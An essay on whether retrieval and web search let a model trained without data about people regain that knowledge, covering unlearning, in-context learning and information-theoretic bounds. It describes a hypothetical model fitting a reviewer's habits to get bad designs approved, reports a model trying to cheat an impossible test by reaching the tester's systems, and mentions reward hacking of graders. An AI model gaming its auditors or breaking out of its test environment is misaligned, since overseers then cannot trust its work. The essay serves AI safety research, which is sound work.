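# Whether retrieval and web search give back the knowledge of humans that a restricted model's training left out

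## Models trained without data about people, and how they come to read outside text

People wrote nearly all the text that large language models learn from, and much of it is about people, so the models learn how people reason, what they like to hear and what they tend to overlook. Some AI safety researchers consider this knowledge hazardous and propose removing information about people from the training data. The resulting *restricted model* could not easily predict, please or manipulate its users.

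The fullest argument for training models without data about people appeared in 2019, when language models mostly answered from what they had learned in training. Models now search the web, query document stores and open files while they work. A restricted model with any of these tools can come across the text that its developers kept out of its training. The effect on the protection depends largely on which knowledge the developers removed and why.

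### What a human model is

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) use "human model" to mean anything a system learns from expressions of human values (stated preferences, observed behaviour, approval) or from the processes that produce those expressions. They also include attempts to imitate other parts of human thought and behaviour. Their example is a very accurate predictor of whether people will answer yes or no to a description of an outcome. A slightly broader definition, which suits language models better, is that a human model is whatever inside an AI system lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or will do. It need not be a separate part of the system. A chatbot that can tell which of two emails will annoy the recipient has a human model, even though nobody set out to build one.

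A developer who wants to exclude "knowledge about people" could mean several things. General psychology is knowledge of how people tend to form beliefs, which errors they make, and what flatters or persuades them. Social facts include laws, companies, prices, customs and who holds which office. Operator information is narrower and covers the particular people who run, instruct or check the system, such as what the reviewer rejected last month and why.

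A model can understand human psychology without knowing anything about its particular operators, or the reverse. Someone who doesn't know who sits on a grant committee can still write a persuasive application, but a list of the members' names is of little use to a system with no notion of persuasion. Psychology is spread thinly through almost everything people write, so a filter has to remove an enormous amount of text to get rid of it. Operator information concerns a handful of people and changes from week to week. For most operators, the training data probably contained very little of it, so filtering makes little difference, and a single file on a shared drive may hold most of the information that exists.

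### Why leave people out

Kumar and Garrabrant start by distinguishing what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approval after a limited look. A human model captures the procedures. They worry that a system that has learned these procedures will satisfy them without giving people what they want.

Kumar and Garrabrant illustrate this with a transit system. Engineers have built a very capable AI and want it to design the mass transit of a new city. They are not certain that it is safe, so they first test it on a made-up city, then on stranger made-up cities, and it produces reasonable designs with supporting metrics and arguments. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should go ahead with the real city depends in large part on whether the system models humans. If it does not, a design that looks good to the engineers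 is fair evidence of a good design, because the system had little means of tailoring it to look good to them. If it does, it may have fitted the design partly to the engineers' judgement, which is all they have to check it with.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one design in five is good, and the engineers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. An approved design is then good with probability (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 69%. If the system knows what the engineers look for, and 80% of its bad designs get through as a result, an approved design is good only about 22% of the time.

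The engineers want an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant express this independence as low mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditing process. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. They compare the audit to an exam, where a mark reflects knowledge of the subject if the student studied the subject. If the student studied past papers instead, the mark reflects skill at passing, and the higher it is, the less it reveals about anything else.

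Leaving out the human model does not entirely remove the problem. When engineers reject a bad design, debug the system and try again, they select for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this "outer-loop" pressure weaker because it acts only when somebody audits and rebuilds the system, whereas a system with a human model can select for approval during its own search for an answer.

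Their other main reason is the risk from bugs. Engineers seldom build exactly what they designed, so every system close to the intended one should be safe too. Suppose, as a toy example, that a plus sign in the system's objective becomes a minus. The damage is probably limited if the objective was to solve puzzles, but if it was something close to human preferences, the system might work towards what people least want. Kumar and Garrabrant treat manipulation as part of the same risk. A good psychological model reveals the mistakes people will make and the loopholes they will miss, which makes it easier to break into secured systems, hide activity and mislead supervisors. In their view, a small design change is enough to turn a system that models people accurately into one that manipulates them. They add a security concern, that a system whose objective includes human values gives outsiders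 something to threaten, and two more speculative ones, that detailed models of people might themselves deserve moral consideration or might behave like agents in their own right.

These arguments have no experiments behind them, and the two authors call them less than decisive. They also list drawbacks. A system without a human model is harder to put to use, because information about what counts as useful usually comes from people's wishes. Nobody knows how to automate turning a vague request into an exact specification without modelling the person who made it. The two authors conclude that whether to model humans at all is a "configuration bit" that designers should probably set early. MIRI, an AI safety institute, passed this conclusion on to readers in its *February 2019 Newsletter* (2019).

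Each reason applies more to some kinds of knowledge than to others. The sign error matters when a system understands well what people in general want. The audit argument depends much more on knowledge of the particular auditors, such as what these engineers check and what they let pass, which is operator information as much as psychology.

### STEM AI

A year later, Hubinger (2020) described the clearest concrete proposal, "STEM AI", in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure it is not reasoning about anything else. The expected benefit is that the model would be much less able to trick people than one with complex models of human behaviour.

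Hubinger was not especially optimistic about STEM AI. He thought the best possible version would probably still have goals that conflict with people's, so safety would depend on preventing such goals from forming in practice, which the absence of human models might make easier. The sandbox is also imperfect, since a model that reasons only about things inside it could create other models that reason about things outside. STEM AI could earn enough from protein folding or nanotechnology to fund the project, but it cannot help align other AI systems with people, because its safety comes from not reasoning about people. If it produced new technology without any progress on alignment, the world could become more dangerous than before.

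The STEM AI proposal restricts the training data and also requires the running model's thinking to stay in the sandbox, which no choice of training data can enforce alone. Researchers have since filtered single subjects, mainly hazardous biology, out of the training data of real language models, which tests the data restriction. A related proposal, the "behaviorist genie", is for an AI that would model minds in no more detail than a short list of approved, crude models allows.

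### Weights, context and learning without training

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, until the model predicts its training text well. The model learns from its training data only through these adjustments. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed.

The *context* is the text a model receives as input, including the instructions, the question, any documents, and notes the model itself has written. It can change with every request. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, then froze it and varied only the context. The context could hold 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), enough for ten to a hundred worked examples. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. It could also use an unfamiliar word in a sentence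 after a single definition. They called this use of the context *in-context learning*, and found that examples tended to help larger models more.

A model that does well from a few examples may be learning something new, or it may be recognising a pattern it met in training. If it is mostly recognising patterns, pages about people will help a restricted model less, because it learned nothing about people in training that it could recognise.

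*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how well models use material that is new to them. It has 500 contexts, written by experts, containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have met in training, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on that knowledge. The one model tested without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% on average, and the best of them, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Reading therefore supplied knowledge that the weights lacked, though far from reliably, and many of the failures came from models ignoring the context. The percentages are better read as a floor than as a limit, because the tasks were hard by design (a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every item on a checklist) and GPT-5.1 is well behind the models of late 2026. The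 models tested were also not restricted ones, so they already knew what a court is when they read the fictional legal code.

### Three ways to read

*Read access* is any way a running model gets outside text. Its common forms differ in who picks the text and how much of it the model receives.

A laboratory trains a model only on chemistry and physics. It wants a better battery electrolyte, the liquid that carries ions between the electrodes, and gives the model a required voltage range, temperature range, minimum conductivity and flammability limit. The model proposes formulations, and a safety reviewer decides which ones to test. This works well enough that the laboratory wants the model to do more, so it adds web search and access to the laboratory's shared folder. The folder holds about 400 pages of test results, review forms with the reviewer's reasons for each rejection, group meeting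 minutes and the test bench rota.

One way to connect the folder is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a name that comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* lays out the usual steps for developers:

1. Split. A program cuts the documents into chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The retrieval service of OpenAI uses 800 tokens by default, with each chunk overlapping the next by 400.
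2. Index. A separate embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers, such that chunks with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the program stores them.
3. Match. When a request arrives, the program converts it in the same way and picks the nearest chunks. Many systems add a keyword score, because embeddings can miss exact strings such as an error code.
4. Insert. The program pastes the chosen chunks into the context along with the request. Anthropic got better results from 20 chunks than from 5 or 10; OpenAI's service returns at most 10 unless the developer raises the limit, which can go to 50.

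None of these steps sorts passages by whether they concern people. If the model searches for why a fluorinated solvent failed in March, the nearest chunk may well be the review form, where the reviewer notes the solvent's flash point and a general distrust of any result from a single cell. The same 800 tokens then contain both the chemistry and the reviewer's habits. OpenAI's service can also return the file name and labels such as the author. Anthropic's improvement on the method adds more context by having a language model write 50 to 100 tokens for each chunk, explaining its place in the document. Together with keyword matching and a second round of ranking, this cut the share of relevant passages that the search missed from 5.7% to 1.9%. The explanations would also tend to restore details of who was involved and when that were lost in splitting the document, and a model with ordinary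 knowledge of people would be writing them.

Lewis and colleagues ran a small test of how far a model can rely on facts stored outside its weights. They listed 82 world leadership posts that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system who held each one, using a Wikipedia index from either date. With the matching index, it answered 70% correctly for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the wrong year's index, accuracy fell to 12% or less. Swapping the index updated these social facts without retraining. But the model had been trained on ordinary text and did not need the index to explain what a president was.

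Web search usually gives the model more control. In the simple version described in Microsoft's documentation, the system forwards the user's question to a search engine and answers from the top results, without any planning. In the "agentic" version, the model manages the search itself. Anthropic's Claude models decide when to search based on the prompt, and the service runs the search and returns the results. This can repeat many times within one request. OpenAI's web search tool has separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within a page.

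The electrolyte model might search for how a certain ether breaks down at high voltage, open a paper, and note that samples from one supplier behaved differently. It might then search for the supplier and, two pages later, reach a news report on a battery recall in which engineers explain what their inspectors failed to notice. Each query followed from the chemistry, and nobody chose the recall story. The laboratory could have looked through the contents of a document store beforehand, but it can't list in advance the web pages the model will read, because what the model reads next depends on what it has just read.

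Direct file access can be simpler still. Anthropic advises developers that a collection of under 200,000 tokens, about 500 pages, can go into the prompt whole, without retrieval, and the laboratory's folder is small enough for this. The model then receives every review form, along with the minutes and the rota, with no selection for relevance. The folder contains a series of decisions with reasons attached, which is much closer to what one would need to predict the next decision than a stray remark by the reviewer that RAG might have turned up. When a folder is too large to include whole, an agent can list the files and choose which to open, a process similar to browsing.

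### What the guarantee covers

The *data-curation guarantee* is the claim that a model lacks some knowledge because its training data did not contain it. A little notation makes its reach clear. Write D for the training data, θ for the weights that training produces from D, C for the context and t for the task. The model's answer a is then a draw from a probability distribution:

a ~ π<sub>θ</sub>(· | C, t)

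*From Context to Skills* (2026) uses nearly the same expression, without the θ, to define the problem of solving tasks over an unfamiliar context without changing the model's parameters. Curation controls D and thereby constrains θ, but its guarantee does not cover C.

The guarantee still holds when the laboratory switches on search and opens the folder, because the weights have not changed and contain nothing about the reviewer. But the answers depend on both θ and C, and people were left out of the training data so that the answers would be good formulations rather than ones that had come to fit the person who approves them.

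The guarantee is also a little weaker than it sounds, even for the subjects it covers. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them. A transit problem concerns passengers, and a puzzle carries traces of its designer. The electrolyte specification's temperature range and flammability limit give clues about where the users live and what they fear. Removing a subject from D doesn't settle what a capable model could infer from the remaining data, or how quickly it could learn the subject from C, since a model can lack knowledge of a subject and still be able to learn it.

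Reading literally undoes the guarantee in one arrangement, where retrieved text is turned into trained parameters. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) presents a method for doing this. A language model makes predictions with the retrieved passages, and an added memory component is then trained so that the same model makes similar predictions without them. The original weights don't change, but the system now includes trained parameters shaped by the retrieved text. If the laboratory did this with its shared folder, the reviewer's comments would become part of the training data, and the laboratory could no longer give the guarantee.

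## The view that reading cancels the guarantee

The data-curation guarantee is worth little if a model that only reads a page can behave much as though it had trained on that page. Researchers developed this argument for hazardous subjects such as weapons, and with some changes it also applies to knowledge about people.

### Unlearning and how a prompt undoes it

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) considers developers who try to make a model unable to do something, such as help build a bioweapon, by *unlearning*, or removing knowledge from the model after training. Unlearning began as a privacy tool for removing a person's records, and by that standard it succeeds once the model is indistinguishable from one retrained without them. Preventing help with bioweapons is a different aim, because the relevant knowledge may have come from anywhere in the training data and success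 depends on whether the model can still help. An unlearning method can therefore fully meet the privacy standard and still leave the model able to help build a bioweapon.

It can fail because of in-context learning. Shumailov and colleagues count as knowledge anything available to the model, whether it sits in the parameters, in the prompt or in documents the model can retrieve, and unlearning reaches only the parameters. *Ununlearning* is their name for what happens when "previously removed or never learned knowledge" enters through the context. In their notation, M is the original model, X̂ is the forbidden knowledge, and M̂ is the model after unlearning X̂. They claim that, for a suitable prompt,

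M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

In words, the unlearned model with the prompt handles the forbidden subject about as well as the original model did without it.

The paper's illustration uses six basic features, called axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Concepts built from these are called theorems. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose the developer forbids tigers and removes the concept perfectly. "Big" and "striped" have to stay because the model needs them for zebras, so one sentence saying that a tiger is a big striped cat restores the concept. Removing "striped" as well would leave the model unable to reason about zebras. In a second example, the developer deletes every use of the word "bomb", a user describes a substance with the right properties under another name, and a model that still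 knows enough chemistry works out the recipe.

Better unlearning would not help. At best, an unlearning method could produce a model equivalent to one that never trained on the forbidden data, and the sentence about big striped cats works on that model too. The argument therefore also applies to restricted models whose developers filtered the training data from the start.

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) go further, warning that a model may rebuild a removed capability, such as a route for synthesising a chemical, by recombining the harmless knowledge it kept, without anyone supplying the definition.

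*UnUnlearning* makes an argument but reports no experiment. It doesn't measure how close the two sides of the ≈ are, or how long the prompt must be to get them close, and a laboratory would want to know both before acting on the argument. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description alone. Their tiger example takes one sentence to restore because they picked six features that make this possible. A description that short may not be enough to restore knowledge of bioweapons or of people.

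### From tigers to reviewers

The electrolyte model's training left out the concept of a safety reviewer, but it covered measuring instruments in depth, including thresholds, noise, drift and systematic error. The developers could not have removed these concepts without ruining the model's chemistry. They make a reviewer easy to define, as a process that takes in a formulation and returns "accept" or "reject", with a threshold on flash point and little weight given to any result from a single cell. With forty review forms in its context, the model might fit the reviewer's decisions the way it would calibrate a sensor, and then propose formulations the reviewer is likely to accept, without needing to represent the reviewer as a person.

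This is probably the best version of the argument as it applies to people, and it undermines the audit, which was one of the main reasons for leaving people out. The argument is weaker for psychology. The sentence about tigers works because the model already knows every other word in it. If the group's minutes record that the reviewer gets defensive when someone senior is in the room, the model has to understand "defensive" and "senior". A definition of either will use more words of the same kind, and a corpus of chemistry and physics contains little to learn them from.

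The two cases also differ in who writes the prompt. In *UnUnlearning* it is an adversary, who knows the forbidden concept and wants the model to have it. The laboratory has no adversary, and the review forms reach the model because they contain chemistry. This is worse in one way, since the protection can fail without anyone attacking it. But an adversary sets out to explain the concept to the model, while the people who filled in the review forms were writing for colleagues and left out everything that colleagues already know.

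*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes a developer who removes all of one person's records and retrains the model from scratch. A user then types in a few facts about that person, perhaps public ones such as an address. The model combines these facts with what it has learned from many similar people, and reveals something about the person's health. A developer who removed only operator information would have the same problem, because a job title and two rejections would be enough for the model to apply everything it knows about safety reviewers. A restricted model has no similar people to generalise from, so removing people in general protects the operators from this kind of inference better than removing the operators alone.

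### Reading as a temporary change to the weights

The guarantee depends on a sharp line between weights and context, and some theoretical work suggests that the line is less sharp than it looks. Language models consist of a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which brings in information from the rest of the text, followed by a small feedforward network with its own weights W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that running a block with some context C in front of an input x gives the same result as running it without the context but with slightly different feedforward weights:

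f<sub>W</sub>(C, x) = f<sub>W + ΔW(C)</sub>(x)

The change ΔW is low-rank, meaning it has a much simpler structure than the weights it modifies. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the text, to blocks beyond the first and to more realistic blocks, though the extension was checked only on simple linear regression tasks.

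On this account, opening the shared folder amounts to a small edit of the weights that lasts as long as the folder stays in the context. A defender of the guarantee can reply that the equation holds for any text and any model, including a page of Linear B that the model cannot read. The ΔW a page produces also depends on the original weights, so the same review form would edit a restricted model and an ordinary one differently. The equivalence shows that reading can have the kind of effect training has, but not how much of that effect a restricted model would get.

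*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that large models sometimes generalised better from new facts they read in the context than from the same facts learned through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. However, these models had already had ordinary training, and a short round of fine-tuning is a much weaker alternative to reading than training on years of human writing.

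### How much can reading carry?

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted low mutual information between a system's outputs and the process that audits them. Information theory limits how much reading can raise it. Let P be the facts about people that the developers want to keep from the model, θ the weights, Q the task, R all the text the model reads during the run and Y its output. I(Y;P) is the mutual information, in bits, between the output and those facts, and it is zero if the output reveals nothing about them. H(R) is the entropy of the text, which measures the uncertainty about it before anyone reads it.

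1. The model computes Y from θ, Q and R. Processing cannot create information about P that was not in the inputs, so I(Y;P) ≤ I(θ,Q,R;P).
2. The right-hand side splits into what the weights and task reveal and what the text adds: I(θ,Q,R;P) = I(θ,Q;P) + I(R;P | θ,Q).
3. Suppose that the curation worked perfectly and that the task gives nothing away. Then I(θ,Q;P) = 0.
4. A text cannot carry more information about P than it carries in total, so I(R;P | θ,Q) ≤ H(R | θ,Q).

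Putting these together,

I(Y;P) ≤ I(R;P | θ,Q) ≤ H(R | θ,Q)

If the model chooses its searches partly at random, the random numbers have to count as part of Q. Otherwise a "yes" from the search tool could convey more than the word itself, because the output can also reveal which question the model asked.

If the model reads nothing, the limit is zero and its output is independent of P, as the developers intended. Otherwise, the limit depends on how much text it reads. Vocabularies usually run from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). With a vocabulary of 131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>) tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits. A text of 50,000 tokens, or 40,000 words at about 1.25 tokens per word, can therefore carry at most 850,000 bits. The laboratory's 400-page folder, at roughly 160,000 tokens, raises the limit to about 2.7 million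 bits.

The 50,000 tokens can carry 850,000 bits, which is tiny compared with what training puts into a model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, where the only way to do well is to memorise, and estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, their largest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, could store 5.4 billion bits, over 6,000 times as much. But predicting one reviewer doesn't take billions of bits, and 850,000 bits is enough to record the answers to 850,000 yes-or-no questions about that reviewer.

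The bound supports the view in that, once the curation is perfect, the developers can't lower the limit on Y by changing the training data further. The laboratory can lower it by letting the model read less. Cutting the reading to 5,000 tokens lowers the limit to 85,000 bits, and cutting out the passages about people lowers the middle term, I(R;P | θ,Q), which is the one that matters.

That middle term will usually be far below the limit, because ordinary prose is much more predictable than a random string of tokens and most of what the electrolyte model reads concerns solvents. The bound also does not show whether the model can understand the text, since a page it cannot interpret counts towards H(R | θ,Q) like any other.

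The number of bits of information a system gets also doesn't measure how dangerous that information is. Whether the reviewer ever repeats a measurement is a single bit, but it could be more useful than a year of meeting minutes to a system trying to get a bad formulation approved. A laboratory that limited the number of bits would be controlling the wrong quantity, or at least a very crude stand-in for the right one.

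The premise in step 3 is also idealised, since even the electrolyte specification gives clues about its users. Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters that was meant to be trained only on text from before 1931. When asked about the American president in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of the New Deal legislation. Deciding what to remove is hard too. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* gives the example of a developer who deletes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman but leaves in photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween. Deleting everything red and blue would remove the costumes, but also many unrelated pictures.

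If θ and Q do carry some information about P, the term from step 2 comes back:

I(Y;P) ≤ I(θ,Q;P) + H(R | θ,Q)

A restricted model probably learns little about operators in training and gets most of that information from what it reads in use. The reverse may well be true for general psychology, because a filter that misses a small fraction of a very large training set still lets through a lot of text about people.

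### Security through obscurity

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different route in 2021. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers a system that developers train to answer questions. They want it to answer honestly, but it might learn to predict what a human would say, which earns the same reward wherever humans grade the answers. Christiano calls this the instrumental policy. Hiding information about humans is an obvious remedy, since a system that can't predict people may have to answer honestly.

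He grants that it would work against one version of the problem, in which the instrumental policy reuses a model of humans that the system already has. A system with no information about humans would have nothing to reuse. But like Kumar and Garrabrant, he expects anything people make to reveal some information about them. The dishonest policy could exploit this information, while the honest one might have no use for it. Even hiding information about humans perfectly would not prevent another version of the problem, in which the system learns to translate from its own picture of the world into the human one, because the training questions and answers already contain enough information for that.

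Both points reflect a worry about what security engineers call "security through obscurity", protection that lasts only as long as the other side doesn't find out how things work. Christiano is uneasy about any method that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts about people from an increasingly sophisticated machine learning system, because the system gets better at inferring those facts from scraps of information. He would rather have methods that still work when the AI understands people well.

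His position is less absolute than the view that reading cancels the guarantee. He thought moderate leakage might be fine, although it would make him quite uncomfortable, and he accepted that hiding information defeats his particular arguments for why the problem is hard. He might come back to hiding information if other approaches failed. He was also thinking of leaks through the training environment. A search tool lets in far more information, and in plain language, so someone already uncomfortable with those leaks has more reason to be uncomfortable with search.

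A commenter under the post suggested looking for designs that forget a given subject however often someone tells them about it. Such a design would keep its protection while reading, but the discussion also shows why it is hard to build. A natural method is to train the model against an adversary that tries to extract the forbidden facts from its internal states. That test is uninformative if the adversary already has those facts. Mutual information has the same problem, because it is defined for things that could have turned out differently. It suits operator information, since another laboratory has another reviewer, but it is a poor fit for human nature, since nobody can rerun the training in a world where people are different. The P in the bound is therefore easier to interpret as the reviewer's habits than as psychology.

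### What the view needs

Reading cancels the protection on a fact about people only if the fact is in text that the model's tools can reach, the model comes across that text, and the model can use what it finds.

What the model can reach depends on what people wrote down and where they put it. The folder contains the reviewer's reasons for rejecting a formulation, but a private suspicion that the test bench gives readings that are too high may not be written down anywhere. The model may come across the text by accident, as in the search about the fluorinated solvent, or because the laboratory pasted in the whole folder.

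The tiger argument depends most on the condition that the model can use what it reads. Ordinary models answer many more questions correctly when given the relevant passage, but they can already understand it. The closest experiments on missing knowledge come from computing.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, took three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and made them unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. Then they set programming problems that needed the missing algorithm. The models could run code and got feedback on failed attempts. With no hints, none of the three ever recovered 9 of the 20, which counts against the idea that models of this size easily rebuild what they lost from what they kept. A step-by-step explanation in the prompt changed the picture:

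| Model | Success with no hint | With a general hint | With step-by-step text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

The first of these models went from 0% to 100% on a method for finding the majority element in a list, but only from 0% to 4.7% on Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route using every edge of a network once. So detailed text restored much more than a general hint did. However, the unlearning was approximate. The models still showed leftover knowledge in 4 to 10% of cases on questions designed to detect it, so an explanation that seemed to teach something new may sometimes have revived a memory.

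The pre-1931 model avoids most of that problem because its training data could include hardly any text about digital computers. Levine and colleagues showed it a few Python functions as examples and gave it 100 attempts at each programming problem. It solved some, but every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. Its best answer turned a function that encodes a simple cipher into one that decodes it, by replacing a plus sign with a minus. A model of the same design trained on the modern web did far better. Larger pre-1931 models improve at the task, slowly but steadily.

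The two results fit the picture of axioms and theorems quite well. The models that Zhao and colleagues tested knew programming and lacked only one algorithm, so they had the background to use an explanation of it, while the pre-1931 model lacked the whole subject. A restricted model looks more like the first case when it reads that the reviewer rejects results from a single cell, and more like the second when it reads about someone becoming defensive. The comparison is slightly biased against reading, since the pre-1931 model is weak by current standards and got examples to imitate, not a textbook.

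*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reports that, for models of up to 3 billion parameters, retrieving text they had already seen in training gave 72–92% of the improvement that retrieving new text gave. Most of the benefit of retrieval therefore came from reminding the models of what they had seen, and a restricted model has nothing about people to be reminded of. But the extra benefit from new text was largest in the models with the least training, and a restricted model has had almost no training on people.

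The form of the information also matters. In the tests by Dou and colleagues, where everything needed was in the context, models did worst on tasks that required them to work out a rule from data or operate inside a simulated environment, solving 11.8% on average. Inferring a reviewer's habits from a bare list of accepted and rejected formulations is a task of that kind. But the laboratory's review forms also give the reasons, which leaves a model less to infer and so weakens the guarantee.

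## The view that an untrained model stays safer even when it can read

Someone can accept that reading restores much of what a filter removed and still prefer a restricted model, because a laboratory has more control over knowledge in the context than over knowledge stored in the weights. A model that knows people only from forty review forms may also be worse at handling them than one trained on a large share of everything people have written.

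### Knowledge the laboratory can take away

The laboratory controls the software that runs the electrolyte model's search tool and shared folder, so it can keep a copy of every page that enters the context, cap how much the model reads, or close the folder. If a formulation looks suspiciously well suited to the reviewer, someone can check which review forms the model had read before proposing it, then rerun the task with the reviewer's remarks removed and the chemistry left in. If the proposals change, the remarks probably influenced the design. This would take several runs with the remarks and several without, since a model's proposals vary anyway.

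Developers can't do this with trained knowledge unless they train a second model on different data. They also can't easily trace an ability back to its source. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers don't yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to what models can do. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, as brittle because fine-tuning can often recover what it suppressed. It describes filtering as more robust.

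Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found the same order for medical knowledge. They then improved on filtering by pushing the model away from medical text at intervals during its original training. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as a merely filtered one to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. But these results concern further training and don't show what either model could do with a medical paper in its context.

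Knowledge learned in training may not always be so hard to withdraw. Anthropic has confined dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful uses, to a subset of a model's weights that developers can remove. If that worked for knowledge about people, a laboratory could remove it from an ordinary model for sensitive tasks, and restricted models would lose much of this advantage. Psychology looks hard to confine this way because it is spread thinly through ordinary text.

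The advantage also depends on the laboratory keeping records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that lasted eleven months. On the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on Anthropic's models, a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging of suspicious traffic. Nobody noticed until April 2026. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used a model to check every message those people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. Stored transcripts let a company review past use even when its logging has failed unnoticed for months, but it can't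 review what a model picked up in training this way.

Limits on access can also fail. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once gave a model a cybersecurity test that a configuration error had made impossible. The model tried to cheat by writing and running code on an outside internet service and using it to try to reach the institute's own systems. The attempt set off an alert and did no damage. A model that can run code this freely could presumably also fetch text that never appears in the search tool's log.

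Some of what the model read also remains in its working notes after the laboratory closes the folder. Suppose the electrolyte model reads that one reviewer distrusts single-cell results, and writes in its notes that every result needs at least two cells. In the next session, the model will read this as an engineering requirement. To remove the folder's influence, the laboratory also has to withdraw the notes the model wrote after reading it.

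### Not knowing what to look for

An ordinary model trying to get a formulation approved could look up the reviewer's earlier decisions, then the reviewer's publications, then advice on persuading cautious people. A restricted model might never search for that advice, because it did not learn in training that such advice exists.

This protection works better for knowledge of psychology than for information about operators. A system trained only on chemistry could naturally search for the reason formulation 31 was rejected, and the answer is in a review form. A model that receives the whole folder doesn't need to search.

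The protection probably also weakens as models improve. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (2021), a conversation published by Bensinger, Rohin Shah of DeepMind thought that a system trained only on science would be the lower-risk choice while it was somewhat smarter than people, since it would need a model of people to turn on them successfully. He was much more worried about far more capable versions. A system with goals of its own would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It might learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant did not want to depend on such systems forever either. A model with web search already has a way to learn about people, which Shah's system would still have had to find.

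A member of the audience pointed out that a system might not need to know about people. If it understands agents in general, it could act against whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents in general scary, though less so than reasoning about people. A developer who removes psychology but keeps game theory as part of mathematics would leave the model with some knowledge of how agents behave.

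### Practice at predicting people

Training on ordinary text rewards a model each time it correctly predicts what a person wrote next. Later training usually rewards answers that people rate highly. A restricted model has had no such practice with people. It gets facts from reading the review forms, but it isn't rewarded for guessing the reviewer's next decision.

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish selection inside a system's own search from the weaker selection of the "outer loop", in which people reject a system and rebuild it. This distinction seems at first to support the view that an untrained model stays safer, because a restricted model that never learned to seek approval might seem to face only the outer loop.

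But the contrast in *Thoughts on Human Models* applies while a model is running as well as during training. Suppose the electrolyte model drafts 200 formulations, ranks them by conductivity, reads the review forms and drops every draft that resembles an earlier rejection. The model is now selecting for approval within its own search, although its weights have not changed. The laboratory may even have asked it to do this, since avoiding past mistakes is a sensible reason to read the forms.

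Reading also speeds up the outer loop. In the 2019 account, a rejection changed later designs only after somebody had debugged the system. With a shared folder, the model can read a rejection the next day. Each review gives it a little more information about what gets past the reviewer, without anyone deciding to retrain it.

The remaining argument is about skill. In the invented transit example, an approved design was good about 69% of the time, or 22% if the system knew what the engineers look for. If a restricted model with the review forms could get three in ten bad designs approved, an approved design would be good about 43% of the time. Access to the forms would have done real harm to the audit, but the laboratory would still be much better off than with an ordinary model. The value of this defence depends on how often a restricted model with such material could get bad work approved,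 which nobody has measured for any model.

A model can also practice passing checks without learning about people. Developers often train models on problems that a program grades automatically, and if the program has loopholes, training rewards the model for finding them. A restricted model could learn from such training a general habit of working out what a checker tests for, and could then apply that habit to the review forms.

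### Telling one kind of thought from another

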